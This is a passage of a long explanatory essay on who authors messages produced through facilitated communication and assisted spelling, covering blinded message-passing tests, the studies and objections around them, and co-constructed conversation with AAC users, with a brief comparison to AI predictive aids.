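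A computer system is easier to inspect than a facilitator. It can record what Ruth entered, what it offered and what she selected, and engineers can run it again with different input. Nobody can rerun a session with a facilitator and change only what the facilitator expected. But a record is available only if the manufacturer keeps one, and it shows what Ruth selected, which may differ from what she meant.

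These differences are reasons not to treat every predictive aid as a new form of FC. But they do not protect someone whose device answers for them in words they cannot read, with no record of where the words came from. The comparison with FC is fair in that case, and the AI system may be worse in one respect, because a facilitator had to be in the room.

### Sincerity, fluency and emotional force

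People who defend a message as the user's own often point to the helper's honesty, how well the message reads or how deeply it moved them. These support the user's authorship only if they would be less likely had the helper supplied the content.

A helper's sincerity does not show whose message it is, because sincere people can supply a message without knowing it. Von Osten was sincere, and the students in the study by Burgess and colleagues had no reason to lie about a woman they had just met. Elleseff stresses that the ideomotor explanation does not accuse facilitators of dishonesty, for the same reason. A statement in the message that the words are the user's own does not settle the question either. *Do FCed individuals have telepathic superpowers*, another essay from the critics' website, points out that the disabled person types such statements with the facilitator's assistance. A language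 model can produce the same statement with no input from the user.

A literate facilitator or a language model would be expected to produce fluent text whether or not the user contributed anything. Someone who types 2 words a minute is, if anything, more likely to write a short message full of abbreviations. Ruth's "not Sunday tired" is better evidence of what she means than the polished sentence a device makes from it.

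The emotional force of a message is harder to set aside. At the session in Texas that the Oman Observer describes, 22-year-old Ally Betchan, who does not speak, spelled "Donna knows caring hurts" and then "She loves those who care for her", while her mother, aunt and grandmother smiled. "We see what we see and we know," her aunt said. Ally may have meant every word, but a helper who hopes to hear from her would probably hope for sentences like these, and a language model with a profile of her loving family could easily write them.

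## The blinded message-passing test

If either of two people could have written a message, reading it more closely will not show which of them did. A message-passing test therefore gives the disabled person information that the facilitator does not have. If that information then appears in the typing, it came from the disabled person, unless the facilitator guessed it or found it out.

### The two-picture design

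In the best-known version, a boy and his facilitator sit side by side with a barrier between their fields of view. The tester shows the boy a picture of a key. The facilitator sometimes sees the same picture and sometimes a different one, such as a boat, and she does not know whether the two match. The tester asks the boy to type the name of what he saw while the facilitator supports his hand as usual. A scorer then compares the typed word with both pictures.

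If both people saw a key and the answer is "key", either could have supplied it. Such trials are still useful because they show that the pair can do the task on that day, with that tester and that keyboard.

If the facilitator saw a boat and the answer is "key", the boy has told her something she did not know. One such answer might be luck, but a run of them would be strong evidence that he is the author.

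An answer such as "fgrt" is harder to interpret. Perhaps the boy never chose the letters himself. But he may also have been tired or frightened, or he may have recognised the key and been unable to find the word for it.

The answer "boat" rules out most of these excuses. Fright might stop the boy from typing "key", but it cannot explain why he typed the name of a picture that only his facilitator had seen. The typing didn't break down under pressure either, since it produced a correctly spelled word. The answer depended on what the facilitator expected and not on what the boy had seen, so it fails both conditions of the dependence test.

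### Other ways to keep the facilitator from knowing

The facilitator can also leave the room while the tester shows the boy an object and hides it again, as McGill Office for Science and Society's *Who Is Doing the Pointing When Communication Is Facilitated?* explains. The facilitator then can't glimpse the object round the barrier, but the boy has to remember what he saw. Other researchers gave both people headphones and played different words to each.

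Instead of using pictures, a tester can ask about something that happened while the facilitator was away. *Actually there are published authorship results for S2C/RPM… and they aren’t good*, an essay on a website critical of facilitated communication (FC), contrasts such questions with ones about history or geography, which an educated facilitator can answer herself. The tester needs another source for the right answer, such as a parent, and has to choose questions whose answers are hard to guess.

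A careful tester also measures what the person can do without a facilitator, to see whether they do better or worse with one. Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues (1993, summarized in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*) tested 21 autistic people before they had tried FC, then with a facilitator, and again with a facilitator after 20 hours of training. In both facilitated tests, the facilitators could not see or hear the questions. Some facilitators reported new abilities during the training, but none of the 21 people showed unexpected literacy in the tests.

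### How many right answers are more than luck

Suppose the tester has four pictures, of a key, a boat, a dog and an apple, and both the boy and the facilitator know what they are. In each of 20 trials, the tester draws one picture at random for the boy and, separately, one for the facilitator. If the boy's picture has no effect on the typing, an answer that names one of the four still has a one in four chance of being right, so about 5 of the 20 answers will be right by luck. No guessing strategy can improve these odds, because the draws are random.

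The probability of getting 10 or more right by luck is

P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(20 − k), summed from k = 10 to k = 20, ≈ 0.014

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 answers are right. A tester who sets the pass mark at 10 will therefore pass someone who contributed nothing about once in 70 tests.

Suppose the boy gets 5 right. He has failed, but a frightened boy typing at random would probably have scored about the same, so the tester goes back to the 15 trials in which the pictures differed. In those trials, the answer named the boy's picture once, the facilitator's ten times and neither four times. If neither picture had affected the answers, the probability of ten or more matches with the facilitator's picture would be about 0.0008. The tester needs this second count to tell where the answers came from, because the boy's score shows only that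 he did not pass on the information.

A short test can also fail people who are communicating. Someone who can name the picture 60% of the time would pass about seven tests out of eight, but someone who can name it 40% of the time would pass only about one in four. A longer test would correctly pass more such people.

Most researchers who tested FC accepted any word as an answer instead of offering a list of four. Lucky guesses are much rarer in such a test, so a few right answers would be stronger evidence that the person being facilitated wrote them, provided the facilitator could not work out the answers from earlier trials.

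### Betsy Wheaton

In 1992 Betsy Wheaton, an autistic 16-year-old in Maine who did not speak, appeared to type that members of her family had sexually abused her. Her facilitator was Janyce Boynton, a speech therapist at her school. According to *An Artist with a Science-Based Mission* (Vyse, 2019), which tells the story under a changed name, the authorities removed Betsy and her brother from their parents' home and appointed a guardian to represent her. To find out who was typing, the guardian brought in Howard Shane, a speech pathologist at Boston Children's Hospital.

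Shane showed Betsy and Boynton pictures of familiar objects, sometimes the same picture and sometimes different ones. The typed answers correctly named only objects that Boynton had seen. Shane also asked Betsy simple questions about her life at home that Boynton could not answer, such as what colour the family's car was, and none of the typed answers was right.

Boynton began to have doubts before she saw the results. Vyse describes how, when Boynton did not know an answer, she noticed herself searching her own mind for something the girl might say. She then realised, "I'm moving this kid's hand", as she told the student newspaper The Daily Orange in *How facilitators control words typed in facilitated communication without realizing* (2016). She gave up FC and persuaded the school system to ban it, and Betsy and her brother went home.

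Shane tested only one pair, but that was the only pair the guardian needed to know about. The result showed that the typed accusations were not Betsy's testimony, and so gave no reason to believe them, though it could not show what had or hadn't happened in the family.

### A test by people who expected success

The O.D. Heck Center, an institution for people with developmental disabilities in Schenectady, New York, took up FC in 1991. Three staff members trained at Syracuse University and came back to train the rest. Ray Paglieri, who directed the autism programme, told Frontline that he had thought many of his clients, perhaps all, "may, in fact, have normal intelligence". He and three colleagues set out to prove it in a study published as Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz (1993).

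The researchers chose the programme's 12 most competent typists, nine of whom were said to type full sentences or hold long conversations, and nine facilitators who firmly believed in the method. According to *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, an essay on the critics' website, the facilitators told the participants beforehand that the purpose was "to show others that facilitated communication is real". All 12 agreed through FC to take part. The researchers let the participants get used to the room, used pictures of everyday things and gave them breaks.

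The test had three conditions. In the first, only the participant saw the picture, and the facilitator supported the typing. In the second, the facilitator could encourage the participant but not touch them. In the third, the participant and the facilitator both saw pictures, which were sometimes the same and sometimes different. Judges unfamiliar with FC scored the answers.

In 180 trials, the judges found no answer that clearly named the participant's picture. When the participant and facilitator had different pictures, the only ones named correctly were the facilitators'. Other answers were unintelligible or were real words unrelated to what the participant had seen, and the essay suggests that the facilitators were guessing.

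The researchers had given FC every advantage they could think of, so their result is hard to blame on hostility or badly chosen participants. The participants did not freeze, since they produced plenty of answers and the researchers also recorded spontaneous facilitated remarks between the tasks.

### Eleven children in Finland

Supporters of FC could still say that the researchers had tested the wrong people, and that FC worked for others. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, tried to meet this objection by testing every child who regularly used FC in two schools in a Finnish city. The 11 children were aged 7 to 15 and had used FC for one to three years. All had been diagnosed with a severe disability, but staff considered six of them to be of normal or superior intelligence because of their facilitated typing.

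The researchers also tried to make the test feel ordinary. The school's own speech therapist ran it, mostly in her usual room, with facilitators whom the schools considered their most successful. Instead of using screens, she held each sheet of paper out of the facilitator's sight or asked the facilitator to close their eyes. Any peeking would have produced more right answers and made FC look better than it was.

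| Task | What the facilitator knew | Right or partly right |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | Saw the same object | 63 of 72 |
| Name an object | Saw nothing | 1 of 41 |
| Name a picture | Saw a different picture | 0 of 34 |
| Describe a picture | Saw one loosely related word | 0 of 35 |
| Copy a written word | Saw the same word | 18 of 28 |
| Copy a written word | Saw a different word | 2 of 72 |
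| Write one's own name | Knew the name but could not see the keyboard | 0 of 8 |

Altogether, 81 of 100 answers were right when the facilitator knew what the child had seen, and 3 of 190 were right or partly right when the facilitator did not know or could not see the keys. The familiar objects make the clearest comparison. The pairs named almost none of them while the facilitators' eyes were closed, then 83% of the same objects when the facilitators could look, so the words were not too difficult.

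The picture descriptions show how a facilitator can turn an expectation into a full sentence. Each child saw a rabbit asleep in a cage, while the facilitator saw only the word "sleeps". No answer mentioned a rabbit or a cage, but several mentioned a sleeping girl. One boy's fluent answer was that a girl was sleeping in bed and it was night. A psychologist had credited this boy with superior intelligence and a photographic memory. He never resisted the facilitator's guidance, and Saloviita and colleagues suggest this made it easier for the facilitator to write through him.

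When the written words differed, the facilitator's word appeared in 35 of the 72 answers. Most of the other answers were nonsense, so about half of these trials show only a failure to give the correct word.

The three successes were weak. One was "pocketknife", which the facilitator had seen in an earlier round and the pair had also typed just before, when the child was looking at a ball. In another, a child who had read "boy eats" typed "boy boy yes drives". The third child typed "end of writing" before "watch". Neither child who copied a word could later point to a single letter when asked. Saloviita and colleagues think coincidence, or a facilitator accidentally opening their eyes, could explain both answers.

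In the last task, the therapist asked each child to type their own name. The facilitators knew the names but had their eyes closed, and the typing produced strings such as "hareq". The therapist then quietly turned the keyboard over. Two children turned it back, but the others kept tapping the blank side with a facilitator's hand supporting theirs, which suggests that they were not choosing letters.

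Two of the children could already write short words alone, and they wrote worse with a facilitator. One girl, typing alone with all ten fingers, described a picture of a teddy bear eating honey as "nallesyö hunajaa", which is correct except for a missing space. With a facilitator who could not see the picture, she typed "ollo illoillo oppi", which means nothing. A boy who could write his name with a pen typed "gåujy" with a facilitator whose eyes were closed. If the facilitator only steadied the hand, as the theory of FC holds, these children should have typed at least as well with help as they did alone.

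None of the 11 children showed that they could communicate through FC. After the researchers reported this to the staff, the special school stopped using it, but the other school kept using it.

### The reviews and the exceptions

Other studies had reached the same result for years. Mark Mostert reviewed the research published between 1995 and 1999 and found no support for FC in controlled studies that kept the facilitator from knowing the answer. Saloviita and colleagues then reviewed the research published since 1999 and found that every study with controlled message-passing trials went against FC, while every study that only observed facilitated typing or analysed the texts supported it. One research team failed to find authorship in its controlled trials but claimed evidence for it from clinical experience.

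The International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication set up a committee to settle its position on facilitated communication. The committee's review, *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), led by Ralf Schlosser, sorted the literature into experiments that tested authorship, quantitative and qualitative descriptions of facilitated texts, and anecdotes. It counted only the experiments as evidence of authorship, because a text can be described the same way whoever wrote it. The committee found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". Bronwyn Hemsley and colleagues updated the review in 2018 and found no new evidence that disabled people were the authors.

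A few studies with some blinding did report success. Cardinal, Hanson and Wakeham (1996) tested 43 students repeatedly in their classrooms and reported that some could type single words that their facilitators had not seen. They argued that participants in earlier studies had failed because they had too little practice with the test. Weiss, Wagner and Bauman (1996) told stories to a 13-year-old boy and reported that, in two of three trials, he answered questions about the stories through a facilitator who had not heard them.

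Mostert examined the controls in the positive studies and rejected their conclusions. Repeated sessions in a working classroom give information many chances to leak. For example, a facilitator can become familiar with the words, and someone who has seen the word can give it away with a small unconscious movement, as Clever Hans's trainer did. Practice is a reasonable explanation for the positive results in principle, but 20 hours of training made no difference in the study by Eberlin and colleagues. A real ability should also have shown up under stricter controls, but it did not in the later controlled trials.

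### Assisted spelling remains untested

Assisted spelling has no comparable record. In 2017 Schlosser and his colleagues found 108 studies that mentioned the Rapid Prompting Method, none of which had used a message-passing test to check who wrote the messages. They have since widened the search to include Spelling to Communicate and other variants, and found 5,856 publications that mention these methods but none that adequately tested authorship, as The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* reports. Their review, *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, is due to appear in the *Review Journal of Autism and Developmental Disorders*. Vikram Jaswal, who published the 2020 eye-tracking study, objects that its criteria left out other kinds of evidence.

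The *Journal of Autism and Developmental Disorders* was about to publish a message-passing study in 2018 when the mother who had acted as facilitator for her minimally verbal son withdrew her consent. The researchers had planned to recruit several participants but ended up with a case study of one, and the mother had told other people that she was taking part, so readers could have identified her. According to the abstract, which is still online, the researchers ran both blinded and unblinded tests and found no evidence of authentic communication. This is the only formal result of its kind, and it comes from one pair in an unpublished paper.

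The critics' essay on published results describes an informal observation of Dov, a boy who answered factual questions easily through assisted spelling but could not answer questions about parts of his day that his facilitator had not shared. A blinded test should produce this pattern if the facilitator is the source of the messages. But nobody controlled what the facilitator knew, and a child might also find it harder to talk about his day than to recite facts.

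Studies are lacking partly because Soma Mukhopadhyay and other practitioners refuse to take part in blinded experiments, which they say put severely disabled people under undue stress. *Empty Reviews are not Context-Free*, another essay by critics, argues that the missing evidence should count against assisted spelling because facilitators were found to control the messages in FC, a similar method. That is a good reason for suspicion, but it is weaker evidence than a failed test. Researchers have repeatedly found that answers typed through FC matched what the facilitator had been shown, but they have hardly tested assisted spelling for this.

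Alexandra Woolgar, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, was running blinded tests of assisted spelling in July 2026, according to the Oman Observer. David Amaral of the University of California, Davis, who thinks that some autistic people may benefit from these methods, told The Transmitter that he would like message-passing tests with enough participants to find out whether spelling works for some and not others. Such a study would have to retest everyone who passed, because if 50 spellers who contributed nothing each took the 20-trial test with four pictures, there would be an even chance that at least one would pass by luck.

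## Objections to blinded testing and the evidence offered instead

Many families and practitioners, and some researchers, object to message-passing tests. In *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing*, a commentary in *Autism Research*, Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues (2026) call for more research on assisted spelling. But The Transmitter quotes them as writing, "More message passing studies are not what we have in mind." Barry Prizant, a speech-language pathologist, used to be more doubtful. In *A 30-Year Journey From Skepticism to Acceptance* (2026), he recalls a 1991 conference panel on facilitated communication (FC) where he and the other panellists asked what people meant by "it works".

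His article appeared in the Summer 2026 issue of *Autism Spectrum News*, a US quarterly. *Autism Spectrum News Issue platforms FC*, an essay on a website critical of FC, counts 27 of the issue's 38 articles as favourable to FC or assisted spelling.

### Fear of failing

Jared Hansen, the parent of a speller, argues in the same issue that message-passing tests are unethical. He asks readers to imagine that they cannot speak, that their body often does things they don't intend, and that they have just begun to spell. Their parents can hardly believe it. Then an expert calls the spelling wishful thinking and asks to test them without their helper. If they fail, people may consider them intellectually disabled for the rest of their lives. "This paralyzes you with fear," Hansen writes, and a speller who freezes fails the test.

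In a message-passing test, the helper can sit in the usual place and give the usual encouragement, whereas the expert in this story takes the helper away. The tester hides only the picture or the question from the helper. Fear could still cause blank or garbled answers, but it would not cause answers that name the picture shown to the helper.

Janie and John Burke, who also wrote for the issue, try to explain those answers too. In a passage that the critical essay quotes, they propose that under intense stress a speller's motor system "defaults to the nearest available external visual or physical cue", such as the facilitator's gaze or muscle tension. On this account, the speller can read and write, and responds to the facilitator's cues only because the test is so stressful.

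The essay replies that the Burkes have admitted a facilitator's slight cues can determine which letters are chosen. If stress lets those cues take over, they could also take over in a police interview or a conversation about surgery, where authorship matters most. The Burkes' account also implies that relaxed participants should do better, but the pairs in Schenectady and Finland failed even though the researchers had taken care to put them at ease.

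In 2020, Jaswal and colleagues tracked spellers' eyes instead of giving them a message-passing test, citing anxiety and unfamiliar settings as reasons. The participants wore glasses with two cameras, a strap tightened behind the head and cables running to a laptop, and they still spelled fluently. In The Transmitter's *Debate unfurls over inclusivity and authenticity in research*, the linguist Katharine Beals asks why this headgear would not have made them anxious too.

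### Skills that a speller may not have

Some supporters say that stress interferes with finding the right word for a picture, which a speller must do before spelling it. But the Finnish pairs could name the same objects once the facilitators had seen them too. When the facilitator had seen a different word from the speller, the pairs nearly always failed even to copy the speller's word, which requires no naming.

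Jaswal and colleagues argue that a message-passing test requires a skill that letterboard users have hardly practised, which is telling people things they don't already know. Adults spend years coaching speaking children to do this, for example by asking what happened at school. Children who cannot speak miss this training, and when some of them later learn to use a letterboard, the lessons are about material that the assistant knows.

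Jaswal Lab's *Video Abstract, Summary and FAQs* compares this with the work of the linguist William Labov, who showed in the 1960s and 1970s that unsuitable tests had led scientists to think African American children were linguistically deprived. The same children proved highly competent when tested in other ways. The comparison is a good warning against inferring a lack of ability from a failed test. But the children Labov studied spoke for themselves, so the authorship of their words was not in question.

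Supporters' other claims suggest that spellers do have the skill. Hansen writes that spellers often tell their partners about experiences the partners knew nothing of, and he counts every such message as proof that they are communicating. Jaswal and colleagues asked their participants to name something they had to wait for, and one spelled "Waiting for my dream girl." If that answer was his own, he had told the assistant something about himself. Perhaps spellers can do this in conversation but not on demand. If so, a researcher could wait for them to mention something that happened while the partner was away, and check it with someone who was there.

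Hansen's examples are weaker evidence than such a check, because nobody recorded what the partner already knew. A facilitator's surprise at a message does not prove that someone else wrote it either, because, as the critical essay points out, facilitators may not realise they are choosing the letters.

### Insult and consent

Hansen also calls the demand for a test dehumanising. He says that nobody makes the users of other communication aids prove themselves this way, and that sceptics once doubted Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking too. He cites the Belmont Report, the US framework for research on people, which requires respect for persons, a balance of benefit over harm, and justice. In his view, a test without the speller's consent or input violates all three.

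A blinded test doesn't have to be done in secret, which would be disrespectful. The tester has to keep the picture from the helper but can explain everything else to the speller, as the facilitators in Schenectady did. Most users of other aids face no such test because nobody holds the board or touches their arm while they choose letters. Not testing may also be disrespectful, because if a helper has been writing the messages, the disabled person has had someone else's opinions attributed to them, perhaps for years, and cannot object.

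Hansen's fear of the consequences is reasonable, because people do misread failed tests. A failure would be evidence about the messages spelled with that helper, but it would not show that the speller is unintelligent or understands nothing.

Jaswal argues that other methods can also answer the question of authorship. In an email printed in *Facilitated spelling* (Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2026), he criticises the recent review that accepted only message-passing tests. He likens it to a review of whether babies know that hidden objects still exist that included only recent studies of whether six-month-olds reach for them. Such a review would find nothing and would miss decades of research that used other methods. The comparison works if the other methods used in assisted spelling also test authorship, which they do only if their results would have been different had the helper been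 choosing the letters.

### Where spellers look

The nine participants in the eye-tracking study were between 14 and 26 years old and had used a letterboard for at least two years. The centre that taught most of them had picked them as skilled users. One assistant worked with all nine. She read a short lesson aloud and asked 24 questions, ranging from "Spell 'decade'" to open questions about the participant's own life. They answered on the board, which she held up, while cameras in their eye-tracking glasses recorded the board and their right eye.

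On average, 94% of the letters were correct for the word being spelled, and each of the nine participants spelled more than 20 correct letters in a row at least once. They looked at the correct letter before their finger reached it 71% of the time, typically half a second ahead. Individual rates ranged from 32% to 99%, all higher than random looking would produce. Six participants never looked at the assistant while spelling.

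These results make it unlikely that the assistant slid the board under a passive finger, since a passive speller would have no reason to look ahead. But people look at what they are about to touch whether they chose it themselves or followed a hint, so a cue could have guided both the eyes and the finger.

Jaswal and colleagues also found two timing patterns seen in ordinary typists. The participants slowed down at the start of each new word and were quicker with common English letter pairs, such as "nt". The researchers take this as a sign that the participants were planning words. However, the assistant could spell too, and if she had a word in mind, her cues might have followed the same patterns. Practice could also have made the common pairs faster.

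The argument that cueing would be too slow holds only if every letter needs its own cue. A person who has spelled thousands of words by pointing might need a cue only where the next letter is uncertain. After "sunfl", for example, they could finish "sunflower" without one.

The study cannot establish who wrote the answers because the assistant knew every question and could guess many of the answers. The researchers could have had someone else ask the questions while she wore headphones, which would have given them the same measurements of speed and gaze, along with answers she could not have supplied. Jaswal and colleagues acknowledge that she sometimes redirected participants or said a word aloud before they had finished spelling it, but they regard this as the ordinary influence of one speaker on another. Jaswal's laboratory overstates the result when it calls the study an "existence proof"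 that some people can express their own thoughts on a letterboard.

In *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, Faure, Legou and Gepner (2021) similarly used movement to study FC, attaching motion sensors to one typist and their facilitator. The typist began to move towards the keyboard before the facilitator did, according to the summary by Nicoli, Pavon and colleagues (2023) in *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text*. But in Kezuka's study, J could also move towards the keys, and her mother still controlled where her finger stopped. Moving first therefore does not show that the typist chooses the letter.

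### Tapping letters that light up

In a 2024 study, Jaswal, Lampi and Stockwell had 31 nonspeaking autistic people do a task without a helper. They based the task on the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, according to *Jaswal et al. (2024)*, Jaswal Lab's question-and-answer page about the study. Letters lit up one at a time on an iPad, and participants tapped each one as fast as they could. Before some rounds the experimenter said a sentence, such as "I should water the backyard today", and the letters then lit up in the order that spelled it. In other rounds the letters spelled the sentence backwards, or meaningless symbols replaced them.

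Someone who knows how to spell "backyard" can predict which letter comes next and tap it sooner. As a group, the 31 participants were faster on the spoken sentences, by tens of milliseconds per letter, and 16 of them showed this pattern individually. The others may not know how to spell, or may have lost concentration during a task with more than 550 targets.

Cueing cannot easily explain these results, because nobody held the iPad or touched the participants. However, the participants did not compose messages, since the screen showed them which letter to tap. The study examined whether nonspeaking autistic people have some of the knowledge they would need to write, and Jaswal says it was not meant to authenticate any method of communication.

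*Illusions of literacy in nonspeaking autistic people*, a critical essay, disputes how much knowledge the study reveals. It points out that 29 of the participants had at least two years of practice on letterboards with the same layout, so they could have learned which letters tend to follow which without knowing what the words mean. The researchers had anticipated this objection and reported that common letter pairs gave no advantage when the sentences ran backwards. The essay counters that a string like "yadotdraykcab" looks so unlike English that nobody would expect the usual patterns.

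As the essay suggests, it would have helped to add a condition in which the letters spelled a sentence that the experimenter had not read out. If participants were just as fast, that would have meant they were relying on familiar letter patterns. If they were slower, that would have suggested they had been turning the spoken sentence into spelling, which is closer to literacy.

Either kind of knowledge would help someone learn to type alone, but it would also make cueing easier, because a speller who knows what usually follows "backy" needs fewer hints.

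Another question in the essay is why people who can tap hundreds of letters on a stationary screen need someone to hold a board when they write. Jaswal answers that all of them are working towards typing without help. The tapping task suggests that aiming a finger at a letter was not the main obstacle, but it does not prove that they could already write without an assistant, because composing a sentence is harder than tapping a letter that lights up.

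### Style as a fingerprint

Nicoli and colleagues looked for evidence of the disabled person's authorship in the text itself. They used stylometry, which counts how often words or short strings of letters occur in different texts and measures how similar the texts are. They collected about 565,000 words of Italian that 17 people, none of whom could write independently, had typed through FC at two centres.

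At the first centre, the same facilitator had worked with all seven users. Nicoli and colleagues reasoned that if she had written everything, the texts should all have had her style. At the second, several facilitators had worked with ten users, so the researchers could see whether a user's style persisted when the facilitator changed. At both centres they detected the user's style alongside the facilitator's and concluded that the texts were "coauthored".

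They write that stylometry cannot show whether the thoughts in a text are the user's or the facilitator's, and that coauthorship does not guarantee that a message reflects what the user intended. Coauthorship in this limited sense is therefore not authorship as the dependence test defines it.

A facilitator who wrote every word could also produce different styles for different users. She might think of one as a poet and another as a joker, and write accordingly without noticing. Nicoli and colleagues doubt that anyone could maintain ten styles with no model to copy. *Facilitated messages attributed to different people show distinctive styles*, another critical essay, replies that novelists invent voices for their characters all the time.

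It is harder to explain how several facilitators could invent the same voice for one user, but they all knew the user and may have read earlier messages or heard colleagues describe them. The user's movements could also affect the style. The essay suggests that a user sometimes hits an unexpected key and the facilitator unconsciously builds an unusual word around it. If each user tends to hit different keys, this could make each user's text recognisable even if the user contributes nothing to its meaning.

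### People who later type alone

The best evidence for assisted spelling comes from people who no longer need the assistant. If someone answers an unexpected question on a stationary keyboard, and no helper can see, touch or speak to them, then no helper can be choosing the letters. Mukhopadhyay's son Tito, who learned to write and type on his own, had published an autobiography by age 11.

Such cases appear to be rare. Mukhopadhyay told a reporter, whose article the Oman Observer reprinted, that only around 15 of the thousands of people who have trained with her went on to write or type by themselves. Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, that would be fewer than one in a hundred. The figure is her recollection, not the result of a follow-up study, and some of the others may need more time. It also doesn't show that everyone else's messages came from the helper, since a speller could choose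 every letter and still need someone to hold the board.

Jaswal, Prizant and their co-authors write in their commentary that they know nonspeaking autistic people who type independently and credit the assisted methods by which they learned. In their experience, learning to type independently can take years. Beals, Hemsley and two colleagues responded in the same journal with *Inaccurate Claims in a Recent Commentary Supporting Facilitated Communication* (2026). Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues answered critics' letters in *Independent typers exist* (2026).

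Much of this dispute is about what counts as an example. Jaswal's laboratory names Jordyn Zimmerman and Hari Srinivasan as people who type independently, and says they learned in different ways. According to *ASHA 2025*, a critic's account of a conference talk, Zimmerman never used any form of FC. If so, she shows that a nonspeaking autistic person can become a fluent typist, but not that assisted spelling is the way to become one. Critics also say that nobody has documented a speller who, typing alone, produces spontaneous messages as sophisticated as those they produce with a facilitator.

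Some sceptics of FC accept that some minimally verbal people can type independently. Connie Kasari, an autism researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, helped to organise a 2023 meeting whose participants included two minimally verbal people who type. She told The Transmitter that she had talked with them online at length beforehand, with no facilitator present, and found them independent and funny. Her co-organiser, Helen Tager-Flusberg of Boston University, said it was "anti-science" to deny that anyone could communicate independently. Howard Shane, who tested Betsy Wheaton, has said that some of his own patients type better than they speak, but only in simple phrases.

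A person who now types independently is the author of what they type. The authorship of their earlier messages remains uncertain, because a helper may have supplied words while the person was still learning. It is also unclear whether the method taught them to type or whether they would have learned anyway. To find out, researchers would have to follow a group of beginners for years, including those who give up, and compare them with similar people who learned to type another way.

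### Looking for a subgroup

David Amaral, the editor who invited the commentary, thinks the debate has become too polarised. He attended a conference for adults who communicate with letterboards, iPads and keyboards, partly to judge whether their helpers were manipulating them. His impression was that there was "little or no manipulation", though he called it "only anecdotal" and said he was no expert. Unlike the authors he invited, he wants message-passing tests used alongside other methods to identify the people who benefit, particularly those who might go on to spell independently.

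Alexandra Woolgar also regards the question as open. "Absence of evidence is not the same as evidence of absence," she told the reporter, and she wants scientists to weigh the danger of a helper's influence against the danger of underestimating people who understand. Besides running blinded tests, she is recording nonspeakers' electrical brain activity to look for signs that they understand spoken language. That work was also still under way in July 2026.

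Some nonspeakers probably understand much more than they can say. According to Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, Tager-Flusberg's own research suggests that about a quarter of nonspeaking autistic people understand language better than they can express it. Brain recordings could help identify these people, but the first results from another project are hard to interpret. Isaiah Grewal, Morgan Barense and Karen Chenausky scanned minimally speaking people while they listened to clear and distorted speech, and reported that they "use more of their brains" than non-autistic listeners. The critical essay on the *Autism Spectrum News* issue points out that this activity could reflect hearing the sounds without understanding the words. The researchers say that imaging can only supplement direct tests of comprehension.

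A clear sign that someone understands language would be a good reason to offer them more ways to communicate, but it would not show that the messages they already spell with a helper are their own. A person can understand a question while the helper chooses the letters of the answer.

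## Messages built jointly with a conversation partner

People who use communication aids often get help from the person they are talking to. The partner finishes a slow sentence, or asks questions that help the user expand one word into a story. In this process, which researchers call co-construction, the two build a message openly, turn by turn. The partner may supply most of the words, as facilitators did, but everyone can hear the partner guessing, and the user can say when a guess is wrong.

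### Offer, response and repair

Smith's *Accessing the Voices of Children who use Augmentative and Alternative Communication* reprints a conversation between a teacher and Sander, a boy of nearly six. Sander pointed to symbols in a book of just under 300 and answered yes or no with mouth movements. He chose "talk" and then "unit", and confirmed that he wanted to talk about what had happened in the unit. He chose "lotto" and confirmed that he had played it. When the teacher asked who with, he chose "kitchen". She asked whether he had played in the kitchen, and he answered no, then looked at the kitchen door. She asked whether he had played with Mari, who worked in the kitchen, and he answered yes.

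The teacher offered each guess as a question. Sander accepted it, rejected it or repaired it with another clue, and she revised her guess. He answered through an independent channel, which is a means outside the helper's control of saying yes, no or something else. The teacher supplied Mari's name, but she didn't move Sander's mouth or turn his eyes towards the door. If he had played with someone else, he could have rejected the name as he had rejected the kitchen.

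She had to interpret his mouth movements, and a hopeful partner might see a yes that isn't there. Someone who knows his signals but not the questions could check her interpretations by watching a silent video of his answers.

Open questions give a child less to go along with than guesses do. The earlier example of a therapist and child discussing a photograph comes from a case study in *Co-construction as a facilitative factor in supporting the personal narratives of children* (Solomon-Rice and Soto, 2010). The therapist asked how the child felt instead of asking "Were you nervous?", so the answer "nervous" was stronger evidence than a yes would have been. She also pointed to the device and the photograph, repeated the child's answers and wrote them on a large sheet of paper, which kept the child's words apart from her own.

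Sometimes the partner doesn't know the answer. Smith describes a student, J, who had watched a video clip while his teaching assistant was out of the room. His device spoke "bad", "boy", "yellow" and "down". The assistant asked whether "yellow" meant something yellow and whether the bad boy had made somebody fall down, and J said yes to both. She then asked, "On a banana?" This was close to a message-passing test, since anyone could compare her version with the clip. Smith's extract ends before J answers the last question, so it shows that J reported the fall but not that he reported a banana.

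Another boy, Noel, spent almost seven minutes trying to describe a picture that his assistant could not see. He chose symbols that looked like parts of the picture, but she went by their written labels and could not make sense of them. This frustrated them both, but at least she did not turn his symbols into a fluent story of her own.

### A man with three words

Rob, a New York lawyer, had a stroke in 1979 that left him able to say only "yes", "no" and "and". He still understood what other people said. Charles Goodwin, an anthropologist, filmed him at home 13 years later and analysed the conversations. Goodwin (1995), in *Co-Constructing Meaning in Conversations With an Aphasic Man*, gives a simple example in which a nurse was pulling up Rob's sock. He made a sound and pointed, she asked, "Up more?", and he said yes. (Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage.)

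Breakfast was harder. The nurse asked whether Rob would like toast. He wanted an English muffin, which people eat toasted, so neither yes nor no was quite right. He said "yes" in a tone that suggested there was more to come, added "no", and rocked his hand from side to side. The nurse then offered him cheese and butter, and he refused both. When she hesitated, he said "no" before she had suggested anything else. His wife suggested jelly, and he gave a short "no" and looked away in frustration. She finally asked about an English muffin, which he accepted enthusiastically. When the nurse asked what he wanted on it, he chose butter.

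Rob had therefore said "no" to butter and then accepted it. His earlier "no" objected to the question, because the nurse was offering toppings before anyone knew which bread he wanted. Goodwin explains that a "no" straight after "Butter?" sounds like a refusal of butter, so the nurse just offers the next topping. Rob broke this pattern by speaking at an unexpected moment, looking away and letting his face show what he thought. In a later paper, *A Competent Speaker who Can't Speak* (2004), Goodwin adds that "no no no" from this speaker regularly meant something different from a single "no".

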